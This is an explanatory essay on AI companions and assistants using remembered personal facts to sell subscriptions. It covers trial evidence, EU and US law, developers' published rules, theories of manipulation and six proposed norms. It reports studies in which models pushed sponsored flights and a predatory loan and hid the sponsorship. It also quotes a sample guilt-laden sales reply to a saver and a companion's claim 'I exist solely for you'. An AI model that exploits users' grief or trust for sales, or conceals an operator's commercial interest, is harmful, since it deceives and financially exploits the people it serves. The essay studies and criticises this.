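The evidence so far either measures a few minutes of engagement or relies on what users report. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a trial that built trust before measuring compliance. For seven days, 22 participants each texted with two partners, a person and a language model, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants did not know until afterwards that one partner was a model. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% of participants complied with the model's request, compared with 18% for the human partner's.

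Ten people agreed to the model's request and four to the human's. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody agreed to both, the figure would be about 18%. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

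The trial suggests that, after a week's acquaintance, a model can persuade someone to do a small favour at least as well as a briefly trained person can. It does not isolate the effect of recognition, because the researchers did not vary how much the model remembered. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than buying a subscription, and users of companion apps know they are talking to software.

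### What users gain, and how many leave

De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from relationships with other people, at least for some groups. Both effects could occur in the same person, who might feel less lonely at first but later see less of their friends.

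Many users also want to be remembered. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* was pleased when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. Others were frustrated when companions ignored information they had deliberately supplied. A Replika reviewer on the App Store complained that the app failed to store important things and kept returning to trivial ones.

For these users, better memory is an improvement, and paying for it is as normal as paying for a better camera. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought his companion was worth $40 because it seemed to understand what it was like to be autistic in a family that did not understand. The purchase may have been good for him, but the sale would be harder to defend if the app had hidden the price until he was attached or made it difficult to cancel.

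Most users do not seem trapped. De Freitas and colleagues report that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. Even among the committed users whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed, six of the 16 relationships had ended, five of them within six months. Far fewer people would probably leave if being remembered made a companion almost impossible to give up.

But an app can lose most of its new users and still have a strong effect on a few. Suppose 95 of every 100 new users leave without paying, and the other five each buy a year's subscription for $115. The app earns $575 from those five, who may have a very intense relationship with the character even though the average user has hardly any.

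### Attached before they pay

The customers who pay the most probably have the longest shared history with their character and the fullest set of memories. This doesn't show that recognition makes people spend, because these customers may have been attached before they paid anything, as the Reddit user who kept renewing seems to have been.

In an invented example, 1,000 people install an app that gives better memory only to subscribers. In the first week, 200 of them become strongly attached for reasons unrelated to memory, such as loneliness or the character's voice. Of these 200, 40% subscribe, compared with 5% of the other 800.

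| | Strongly attached | Not strongly attached | Share strongly attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, with better memory | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Free users, with basic memory | 120 | 760 | 14% |

A survey of this app would correctly find that people with better memory features were almost five times as likely to be strongly attached, and that attached people spent far more, even though memory caused neither the attachment nor the spending in this example. Adjusting for how lonely people say they are would only partly help, because it would not capture everything that draws someone to a particular character.

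The length of a subscription can also make memories appear to increase spending. If a character stores more memories of its user every month, someone who has subscribed for three years will have both more stored memories and more payments than someone who left after a month, even if the memories had no influence on the decision to stay.

A company could separate these explanations by giving the better memory to a random half of its new free users for three months, then offering everyone the same paid feature at the same price. The feature should preferably be unrelated to memory, such as voice calls, because people in the first group might pay for memory just to avoid losing something they were used to. The company should also count cancellations and refunds over the following year, since people who subscribe because a character seems to need them may later cancel for the same reason.

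The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to such an experiment. In it, a friendlier manner did much more than memory to make the chatbot seem like a friend. This suggests that much of people's attachment to a companion may come from its warmth rather than its memory. But the participants had volunteered for a study rather than sought out a companion, and four weeks is short compared with the year or more that some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had spent with theirs.

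## What do laws and developers' own rules say about using recognition to influence people?

Almost no law in force at the end of 2026 directly prohibits an AI from naming, remembering or singling out an adult to sell something. Several laws restrict these practices indirectly by banning manipulation, exploiting people's misfortune or some uses of personal data. AI developers have also set their own rules.

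In one example, Helen tells her AI companion in March that her mother has died. One evening in May it writes, "You told me that the evenings are hardest since your mother died. On the premium plan, we could talk by voice." The plan costs 15 euros or dollars a month, depending on where she lives. Helen knows that she is talking to software, the price is clear, she can easily cancel, and nothing in the message is false.

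### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

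Bringing up Helen's mother just before the offer might meet the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because €15 a month is not a significant loss for most people. But according to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate, so the third condition could be met if the companion made such offers every week and Helen spent her savings on them.

A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again only where significant harm is likely. Grief fits none of these categories well, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans exclude loneliness and "grievances" (apparently meaning grief) from the last one because anyone can experience them. The first ban may still apply.

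Neither ban concerns recognition itself. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the Act was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with other laws, so Helen's case depends mostly on consumer law.

### Exploiting a misfortune

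The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 comes much closer to covering the use of recognition to influence people. It bans aggressive sales practices, including undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer. In deciding whether a practice is aggressive, courts must consider whether the seller knew of and exploited a "specific misfortune" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

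A shop assistant would rarely know that a customer's mother had died, but the companion's maker has a system that stored the death and retrieved it before the offer. Employees' ignorance of the death seems a weak defence, since the company designed the system to find and use such facts. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive has a similar example, in which a trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements to match.

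The directive doesn't require significant harm, so even a €15 purchase could be enough. But the message must be likely to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice and to make them buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The company could cite the trials in which a chatbot's memory barely changed how willing people were to take its advice. Helen's lawyer could reply that those participants were not recently bereaved and the chatbot wasn't selling them anything. The time since the death would matter too, since few people's judgement is still impaired ten years later.

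### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the directive's rules on aggressive practices, according to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so it can't help Helen before December 2027.

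EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes three changes that matter here:

- **Vulnerability.** The current test of who counts as a vulnerable consumer refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new one would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair judgement. A court could then more easily ask how the message affects recently bereaved people, instead of how it affects the average consumer.
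- **Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike a similar existing rule, it would cover every trader with an online interface and not only platforms.
- **Profiling.** Article 12 would ban advertisements targeted with sensitive data, such as information about health, or targeted through profiling at people the trader knows to be minors.

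The Commission's preferred option also included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. That ban would have fitted Helen's case almost exactly, but Article 12 leaves it out. The Commission would be able to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements.

A leaked draft listed ten dark patterns, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*. They include making cancellation disproportionately difficult, constantly pressing people to change a choice they have already made, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. These rules could cover many of the designs found in the audit of five companion apps, but none of the ten patterns involves mentioning a true fact about someone. The draft also had provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

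Lawyers and campaigners disagree less about the aims of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act than about how well it would achieve them. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices. The Commission estimates that the proposal's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much to users.

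### If Helen were fifteen

The Commission published its proposed KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. As Roeingh explains, Article 14 would stop companions and general chatbots that minors can access from reusing, by default, what a minor told them in earlier conversations. By default, then, the companion could not bring up the death in May, whether to sell voice calls or to be kind. It could presumably still use a name from the account profile, because that does not come from an earlier conversation.

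The proposal makes an exception for safety, since a chatbot that has no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the day before could miss something vital. The exception makes the rule harder to apply than a complete ban on memory, because the company must still store the conversation and decide which later uses count as safety, though offering a paid plan clearly would not.

Article 14 would also require companies to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh doubts that companies can easily predict when attachment will become dependency, especially when each message looks harmless on its own. *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia's lower house passed a bill with a similar aim in October 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would make platforms prohibit simulated emotional intimacy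 that fosters children's dependence on AI.

### Remembered facts as personal data

Data-protection law regulates how a company handles personal information, not how persuasively it uses it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company running the app needs a legal basis for storing what Helen said and must tell her why it is storing it. The company can't collect the information for conversation and then use it for an incompatible purpose without her consent or a specific law that allows it.

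It is debatable whether marketing is a compatible use of what people say in conversation. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing can be a legitimate interest of a company, and a company may reasonably want to tell its app's users about a better plan. But people who confide in an AI companion about a death probably don't expect it to use the death in a sales message, and their reasonable expectations count in the legal assessment.

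Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health information, which the app would normally need explicit consent to use. The mother's death doesn't automatically count as sensitive data, because the GDPR doesn't protect data about dead people and the bare fact that Helen is bereaved reveals little about her own health. A stored note that she had been depressed since March would be health data. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly, to include information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a detailed record of her grief might also qualify.

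Helen also has an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. If she objects, the app must stop using her data for that purpose, even if its offers are harmless or useful. This right covers remembering more directly than the bans on manipulation do. It also applies if the app never mentions the death and only uses it to choose the best evening for its offer, because the data and the purpose are the same.

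Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika, an AI companion, €5 million under data-protection law in 2025, partly because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for its use of data and had no adequate way to check users' ages. That decision did not concern the use of memories in sales messages.

### Companion laws in American states

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI companions, though some states have passed their own. These laws often include memory in their definition of a companion product but regulate something other than memory.

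| State law | In force | What it does about memory or selling | Helen's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | Since May 2025 | Stops mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose products to advertise or to customise an advertisement | Probably banned, if the companion counts as a mental health chatbot |
| New York, companion law | Since November 2025 | Includes retaining information from earlier sessions in its definition of a companion | Allowed |
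| California, SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Covers chatbots that can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Allowed |
| Washington, HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Restricts manipulative engagement with minors, including purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship | Allowed, because Helen is an adult |

California's law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours to take a break if they know those users are minors. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a companion more, but legislators removed this restriction.

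Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that they can do so without waiting for a regulator. Helen could not sue under this law, though, because she was not in danger and the company told her that the companion was an AI. Mills also lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the state laws that restrict companion apps.

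Utah's law fits Helen's case best. It lets a mental health chatbot use what people type to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, but not to customise how the advertisement appears. The app could offer Helen its premium plan after she mentioned a bad evening, but it could not build the offer around her mother. The law covers only chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions. It might not cover a companion marketed as a friend, even if many users confide in it as they would in a therapist.

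### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices nationwide. Helen's message is not obviously deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness supports arguments on both sides. Under the statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which would make it easier to act against an app that sold a $15 plan to thousands of grieving users. It also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer patients sold fake cures. But emotional distress alone does not usually make a practice unfair, and the company would argue that Helen could have declined. She also received the voice calls she paid for, unlike the buyers of a fake cure.

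In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. Its questions covered how the companies make money from engagement and use personal information from conversations. Such orders gather evidence and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Earlier that year, advocacy groups had asked the FTC to investigate Replika. Among other things, they alleged that the app promoted its paid version during emotionally charged parts of conversations, which is close to what happens to Helen. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints. The subpoenas it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 concern safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), not companion apps.

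The FTC may also make state laws harder to enforce. In July 2026, it proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with some state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A state ban on certain emotional replies might be a more likely target than a required reminder that a companion is not human. The policy is only a proposal and doesn't repeal any state law.

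### Developers' own rules

Developers' published rules can go further than the law because they can cover behaviour that does little harm to anyone. They apply only to the developer's own models, so they don't affect a companion app that trains its own model. An app that uses another company's model still decides what the model remembers and when to show the premium offer.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public guidance for model behaviour, barred models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users through "psychological manipulation". It also barred them from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal in itself. This would count against ChatGPT using someone's grief to sell a ChatGPT subscription. The guidance is less clear about Helen's companion, because the app's developer can legitimately instruct a model to promote the developer's own product.

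OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. None of the values is specifically about recognition. Care and human agency seem to weigh against the message to Helen, but honesty doesn't, since everything in the message is true. Faithfulness to human intent could support or oppose the message, because the app's developer wants the sale and Helen came to talk about her evening.

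Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses", and may appeal to emotion only when this is "accurate and relevant". A business that builds on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests by exploiting their emotions. The constitution also warns that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

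The mention of Helen's mother is accurate, but it may not be relevant. If Helen had said that typing was painful in the evenings and she wished she could talk instead, the offer would meet a need she had expressed, and the reminder would be partly relevant. If every user received the same offer that week and the software searched for the most moving fact about each one, the death would be relevant only to making the sale. The message could be worded identically in both cases, so an outsider who read only the conversation might not be able to tell which had happened.

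Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but it says in Claude's constitution that firm commitments make sense where their absence would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Selling to grieving people looks like such a case. Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

The two companies' advertising policies differ more than their principles. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, partly because advertising would create an incentive to look for sales in personal conversations. OpenAI allows advertisements in ChatGPT but promised in January 2026 to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. That promise applies to advertisements near a sensitive conversation, but it doesn't clearly cover those shown a month later, when the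 user asks about holidays and ChatGPT still remembers a bereavement they mentioned.

Users generally can't sue a company when its model falls short of the company's published aims, but a company that breaks a definite promise may be deceiving its customers. If OpenAI stated that it never used saved memories about a death to choose advertisements and then did so, the FTC could act on the false statement even if it had no objection to the advertisements themselves.

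### An honest reminder before an ordinary sale

Helen's case is unusually favourable to regulators because a death is a serious misfortune. Most of what assistants remember is much more ordinary. Suppose Priya's language service mentions her sister's wedding and then offers to renew her plan for $60. The wedding is real, Priya knows the service wants to sell her something, and losing $60 would not seriously harm her.

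Every rule on manipulation is harder to apply to Priya, whose language tutor reminded her of a wedding when her subscription was up for renewal. The AI Act requires significant harm. EU consumer law covers exploiting a person's misfortune, and she has had none. The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces might apply if the reminder "materially distorts" what people buy, but the provider would reply that it only gave her a good reason to renew. Most state laws on AI companions don't cover a language tutor. The reminder also meets Anthropic's test of being accurate and relevant, because the wedding is why she started learning Portuguese.

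If Priya lives in the EU, data protection law still gives her some control, because she can object to the use of her data for marketing. But she has to know she can, and care enough to do it over a single friendly sentence. Requiring the service to disclose its commercial interest might not help much either, since "Sponsored" labels did little to protect people in the book experiment.

Some subscribers will be glad of such reminders, which is a good reason not to ban them. But they could also persuade people to keep paying for a course they no longer use. If a service with a million subscribers gained one extra renewal per hundred, it would earn an additional $600,000 a year, though none of those who renewed would have spent more than $60.

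## What norms should an aligned system follow when it recognises a user?

It is probably legal for Priya's language service to mention her sister's wedding and then ask her to renew. Deciding whether an assistant meant to act in people's interests should do this is harder, because everything in the message is true and friendly. Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, but their disagreements help identify what could be wrong with it.

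### When does influence become manipulation?

Manipulation usually means something between reasoning with people and forcing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead people to beliefs they endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuaders are open about their goals. But a greeting is neither an argument nor a threat, so these contrasts don't settle whether it can manipulate. A definition of manipulation is probably too broad if it condemns even the mildest message from the renewal experiment: "Priya, your annual plan ends on Friday. Would you like to renew it for $60?"

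The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the main definitions of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as "hidden influence", which people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Priya can see her name in the message, but she may not notice that it made her read on. If an unnoticed psychological effect is enough to count as manipulation, a large headline is manipulative too. If manipulation instead requires the seller to hide its aim, the message is not manipulative, because the seller openly asks for $60.

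Radim Belohrad defends a definition of the second kind, in which manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. It would cover a tutor that warmly asks Priya on Wednesday about the wedding only so that she will feel closer to it when it asks for money on Friday. But the definition misses open manipulation, such as nagging, guilt trips, or a companion character responding to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you".

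Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. In a strict sense, this covers only influences like subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, which using Priya's name doesn't resemble. In a loose sense, it covers any influence that gives people no reason to act, which includes using her name to get her to renew but also dressing up for a job interview. Jason Hanna takes a middle position, in which non-rational influence is manipulative only if it makes someone's deliberation worse. By that standard, using Priya's name isn't manipulative if it helps her deliberate by leading her to read the price and the deadline more carefully. It may be manipulative if it works as a compliment and she pays $60 partly because of a pleasant feeling that has nothing to do with Portuguese.

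Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influencing people by deception or by "playing upon a supposed weakness". Liking one's own name is hardly a weakness, so the message passes this test too, but timing could change that. In Howard and colleagues' cookie experiments, using students' names had the clearest effect on those who had just heard that they had failed a task. A tutor that used Priya's name only after bad test results, because sales were highest then, would be playing on a weakness.

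Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offers the account of manipulation that best fits the use of remembered facts. Manipulators try to move people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals for them. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, and their emotions draw attention to what matters in the situation. Reminding someone of something true can therefore be manipulative. In one example, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of her job so that she will be too anxious to resist him.

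An assistant that mentions a remembered worry just before making an offer does much the same. Using Priya's name alone is different, because it hardly distracts her from the price. The wedding is harder to judge, because it is relevant to whether she should study Portuguese but could also distract her from how rarely she has opened the course. Noggle acknowledges that there is no set procedure for deciding what is relevant.

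Noggle's account also depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, which makes it hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps those that increase purchases, and so could end up using tricks that nobody chose. Michael Klenk's definition covers this case because it requires only that someone disregards whether a method of influence shows people reasons to do what the influencer wants. If Priya's service tested 200 openings and kept the one that sold the most, without caring why it worked, even using her name might count as manipulation. The definition fits AI products well, but it also classifies a great deal of routine marketing as manipulation.

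*An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews attempts to define manipulation and raises the suspicion that no definition can capture it. Anne Barnhill suggests that people working on practical problems should instead identify which feature of an influence draws the complaint, then decide whether that feature is objectionable. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI, with a taxonomy that covers exploited vulnerabilities, personal targeting and hidden aims such as upselling, and treats whether the user benefits as a separate question.

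### What people expect when they share a fact

Theories of manipulation concern what a message does to Priya, but we can also ask whether the service should have used the wedding in a sales message at all. Under the theory of contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to argue that surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

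*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015) describes these norms in terms of the people involved, the type of information and the conditions under which they share it. A mortgage applicant, for example, may sign a waiver that lets a bank get their credit report from a credit bureau. Priya told an AI tutor about a family wedding so that it could help her prepare. When the company uses the wedding to sell her a renewal, it is acting as a seller instead of a teacher, and is no longer using the information for the purpose she shared it for.

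People who give a service their name expect the service to use it, so an aligned system may do so. It should not use a name in ways they would not expect, as ChatGPT apparently did when it took a name from a billing account and put it in a user's documents.

Nissenbaum treats people's control over their information as only one of many possible conditions, so Priya's choice to switch memory on doesn't by itself make a use of her information appropriate. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies this to AI memory. Someone who mentions an illness while asking for health advice has not agreed to the use of that information in professional contexts, even if they opted in to memory. A company's business model can't define what people should expect either, because then any profitable use would be acceptable. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in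 which leading models used personal details inappropriately at rates of up to 69%.

The theory is harder to apply to a general assistant, which may help with a rash, a job application and a birthday present on the same day, because there are few settled norms for what it may carry from one task to another. Nissenbaum accepts that new flows of information can be improvements, and would judge them by whose interests they affect, by general values such as fairness, and by the purpose of the setting. The purpose of a language course is learning, so reminding Priya of the wedding when she skips practice seems fine. But information that suits the setting can still be used to pressure someone. "Your sister will be so disappointed if you give up" also uses the wedding to encourage practice, but does so by making Priya feel guilty.

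### Six proposed norms

The norms below are proposals, not a summary of any existing law or company policy.

- Recognition should be truthful. An assistant should not pretend to remember something or tell people that they have a special status.
- Remembered facts should serve the user's task and not add pressure to a request that benefits someone else.
- An assistant should be willing to say why it mentioned a fact.
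- It should not claim an exclusive bond with the user.
- Users should be able to see, correct and switch off what it remembers.
- It should show more restraint when money, minors or distress are involved.

Truthfulness is the easiest norm to defend, because a pretended memory gives people a bad reason to trust the advice that follows. The pretence is harder to excuse in an AI system than in people, who often tell kind fibs of this sort. A hotel receptionist who welcomes back a guest they don't remember misleads one person, while a system can tell a thousand subscribers that the same offer is meant for each of them in particular. "I remember" seems acceptable as shorthand for finding a stored note, but "I've been thinking about your sister's wedding" does not, because for most assistants it describes something that never happened.

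Using remembered facts only for the user's task fits what people want from memory. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) mostly hoped for more efficient and personal help, and one of their main fears was that companies would use what they had said to profile and persuade them. But many requests benefit both the user and the company. Renewing, for example, also helps Priya if she really wants to speak Portuguese at the wedding.

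One test of such cases, though few companies would adopt it voluntarily, is whether the assistant mentions remembered facts that count against the purchase as readily as those that favour it. Suppose its records show both the wedding and that Priya hasn't opened the course for four months. The assistant is helping her decide if it mentions both facts, but it is using its memory to sell if it mentions only the wedding.

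Some writers want a stricter standard that would treat developers or their assistants as fiduciaries, who, like trustees, must put someone else's interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if it causes no harm. Correcting the system's behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer still has an interest in keeping users engaged.

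This seems too strict for a shop's own chatbot. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes a general assistant, which should help people make informed decisions, from a brand's representative, which should help the merchant make legitimate sales. A representative can fairly promote the merchant's products, but it shouldn't be able to use what customers have told a general assistant in confidence.

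An assistant probably shouldn't mention something if it has no good answer to "Why did you bring that up?" Models often don't volunteer their reasons. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them to favour certain airlines. When customers asked for a flight with a different airline, the models often suggested a sponsored one anyway. In those cases, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a norm against lying would not have been enough to prevent this.

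A model's explanation may be wrong, because the model can generate a plausible reason that isn't what caused its reply. The company's logs are better evidence, since they can show which note the software retrieved and whether the input included a sales instruction. Even an accurate explanation may not protect people much, judging by the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests that an assistant could decline to answer when a conflict of interest is bad enough for the user.

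Truthfulness already rules out most claims of an exclusive bond, since a model that tells someone "I exist solely for you" is usually talking to many other people too. A separate norm against such claims is still useful because they make leaving or cancelling feel like hurting someone. Fiction is the main difficulty, because a user who starts a romantic story may want the character to say these things and isn't deceived. It seems reasonable to allow this if the character stops when the user wants to leave or is deciding whether to pay.

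Control over memory matters because stored facts can be wrong and people often don't know what a system has kept. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies in which ChatGPT users valued being remembered but felt uneasy about their privacy and only partly understood what it stored. A settings page can't help people who don't know there is anything to look for. With a single off switch, users must give up useful advice to avoid sales messages. Separate permissions for using memory in advice and in selling would be better, and OpenAI's switch to stop memory being used to choose advertisements is a step in that direction.

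An aligned system should show restraint where money is involved, partly because the same price can matter much more to one person than another. Wu and colleagues calculate a user's benefit from a product as V − c/w, where V is its value to the user, c is its price and w is the user's wealth. For a plan that costs $144 a year, c/w is 0.36 for someone with $400 and about 0.0007 for someone with $200,000. The tested models' recommendations reflected this to some extent, but not reliably. When a customer could afford only the cheaper of two flights, the models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time.

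The simplest rule for minors is not to sell to them. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a bill introduced by US Senator Edward Markey would ban chatbot advertising to them. For people in distress, an assistant should keep using its memory to help but stop using it to sell. However, a system may have to learn more about people's age, health and income to know when these rules apply. Rules about which facts an assistant can use to sell avoid some of this, because it can refuse to build an offer around a death, a debt or an illness without assessing how the user is coping.

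### A budgeting assistant with a plan to sell

In January, Owen tells a budgeting assistant that he wants to save $3,000 by the end of the year for a deposit on a flat. At the end of September he has $1,900 and asks whether he is on track. He has saved about $211 a month so far and needs about $367 a month from now on. The app's operator has told the model to sell Premium, a $12-a-month plan that moves money into savings automatically on payday. Owen's bank would do this for free. The assistant could reply in three ways:

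- **Pressure:** "Owen, you told me how much this flat means to you, and I'd hate to watch you lose it. I've saved a Premium place just for you. Shall I start it now?"
- **Open selling:** "You have $1,900 of your $3,000, so you're behind. You'd need to save about $367 a month instead of $211. Our Premium plan could move the money for you every payday. It costs $12 a month, and the company has asked me to suggest it."
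- **Advice first:** "You have $1,900 of your $3,000, so you'd need to save about $367 a month instead of $211. It might help to move the money automatically on payday, which your bank can do for free. Our Premium plan also does this for $12 a month, but you don't need it for this goal."

| Proposed norm | Pressure | Open selling | Advice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful recognition | Fails, because nobody saved a place for Owen | Passes | Passes |
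| Facts serve the user's task | Fails, because the goal is there only to sell | Mostly passes | Passes |
| Willing to explain | Fails, because it hides the operator's request | Passes | Passes |
| No exclusive bond | Borderline, because it claims to care about losing the flat | Passes | Passes |
| Restraint about money | Fails, because it gives no price | Doubtful, because it leaves out the free option | Passes |

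The table leaves out control over memory, which depends on the app's settings and not on the reply.

The reply that pressures Owen doesn't answer his question. If he paid for Premium from his savings, he would have to find $1,136 by the end of December instead of $1,100. On Noggle's account, the reply is wrong because the fear of losing the flat draws Owen's attention away from the price and from whether the plan would help. This explains the problem better than calling the influence hidden, since Owen can see that the assistant wants to sell him something.

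Open selling is harder to judge. The assistant uses the goal to answer Owen's question, gives the price and admits why it is suggesting the plan. Its only fault is not mentioning that the bank offers the same thing for free. A shop wouldn't have to tell customers this, but the app presents itself as a budgeting assistant, so Owen could reasonably expect it to mention a free option. The omission would be easier to defend if the app clearly presented the assistant as a sales agent.

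The norms allow the assistant to recommend Premium when it is a good choice. If Owen had forgotten to move money in four of the past nine months and his bank didn't offer automatic transfers, the assistant could mention the missed months and say that $12 might be worth paying. This is a response to the operator, who might complain that the reply that gives advice first talks a customer out of a purchase.

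The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that many models would not choose the best reply by default. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much and the operator had only encouraged them to recommend it. The experiment on study help is an even closer parallel to Owen's free bank transfer, because some models solved a user's maths problem and then still recommended a sponsored study service that the user no longer needed.

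Telling a model to put customers first does not work reliably. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended sponsored flights less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended them more than 90% of the time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers who write a norm into the instructions would still need to test it in each product.

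Owen could partly protect himself by asking for a comparison before a recommendation. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), asking for a neutral comparison table first reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. But he would have to suspect a conflict of interest before asking.

### Objections

Using people's names and asking about their families is ordinary courtesy, and it seems odd to hold software to a stricter standard than a hairdresser. Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that even manipulation isn't typically bad, because small non-rational influences act as a "social lubricant" that puts people at ease. The proposed norms are compatible with this, because they restrict greetings and friendly questions only when the assistant uses them to press people into something that benefits someone else. But this defence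 of courtesy is weaker over a long relationship. An assistant that is pleasant every day for a year may sell more renewals than one that sends a single pushy message, even though none of its messages breaks a norm.

Recognition can also help people keep to health advice they have chosen to follow. People drank more water when a robot referred to what they had said or done, and many would welcome similar help with exercise or medication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger example, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and someone manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Most people would probably forgive this, though they would prefer an honest method. An assistant can usually use an honest method. For example, when someone decides to stop smoking, it can ask whether they want to be reminded of their reasons if they waver.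 If they say yes, the norms allow the reminders because they serve the user's own task.

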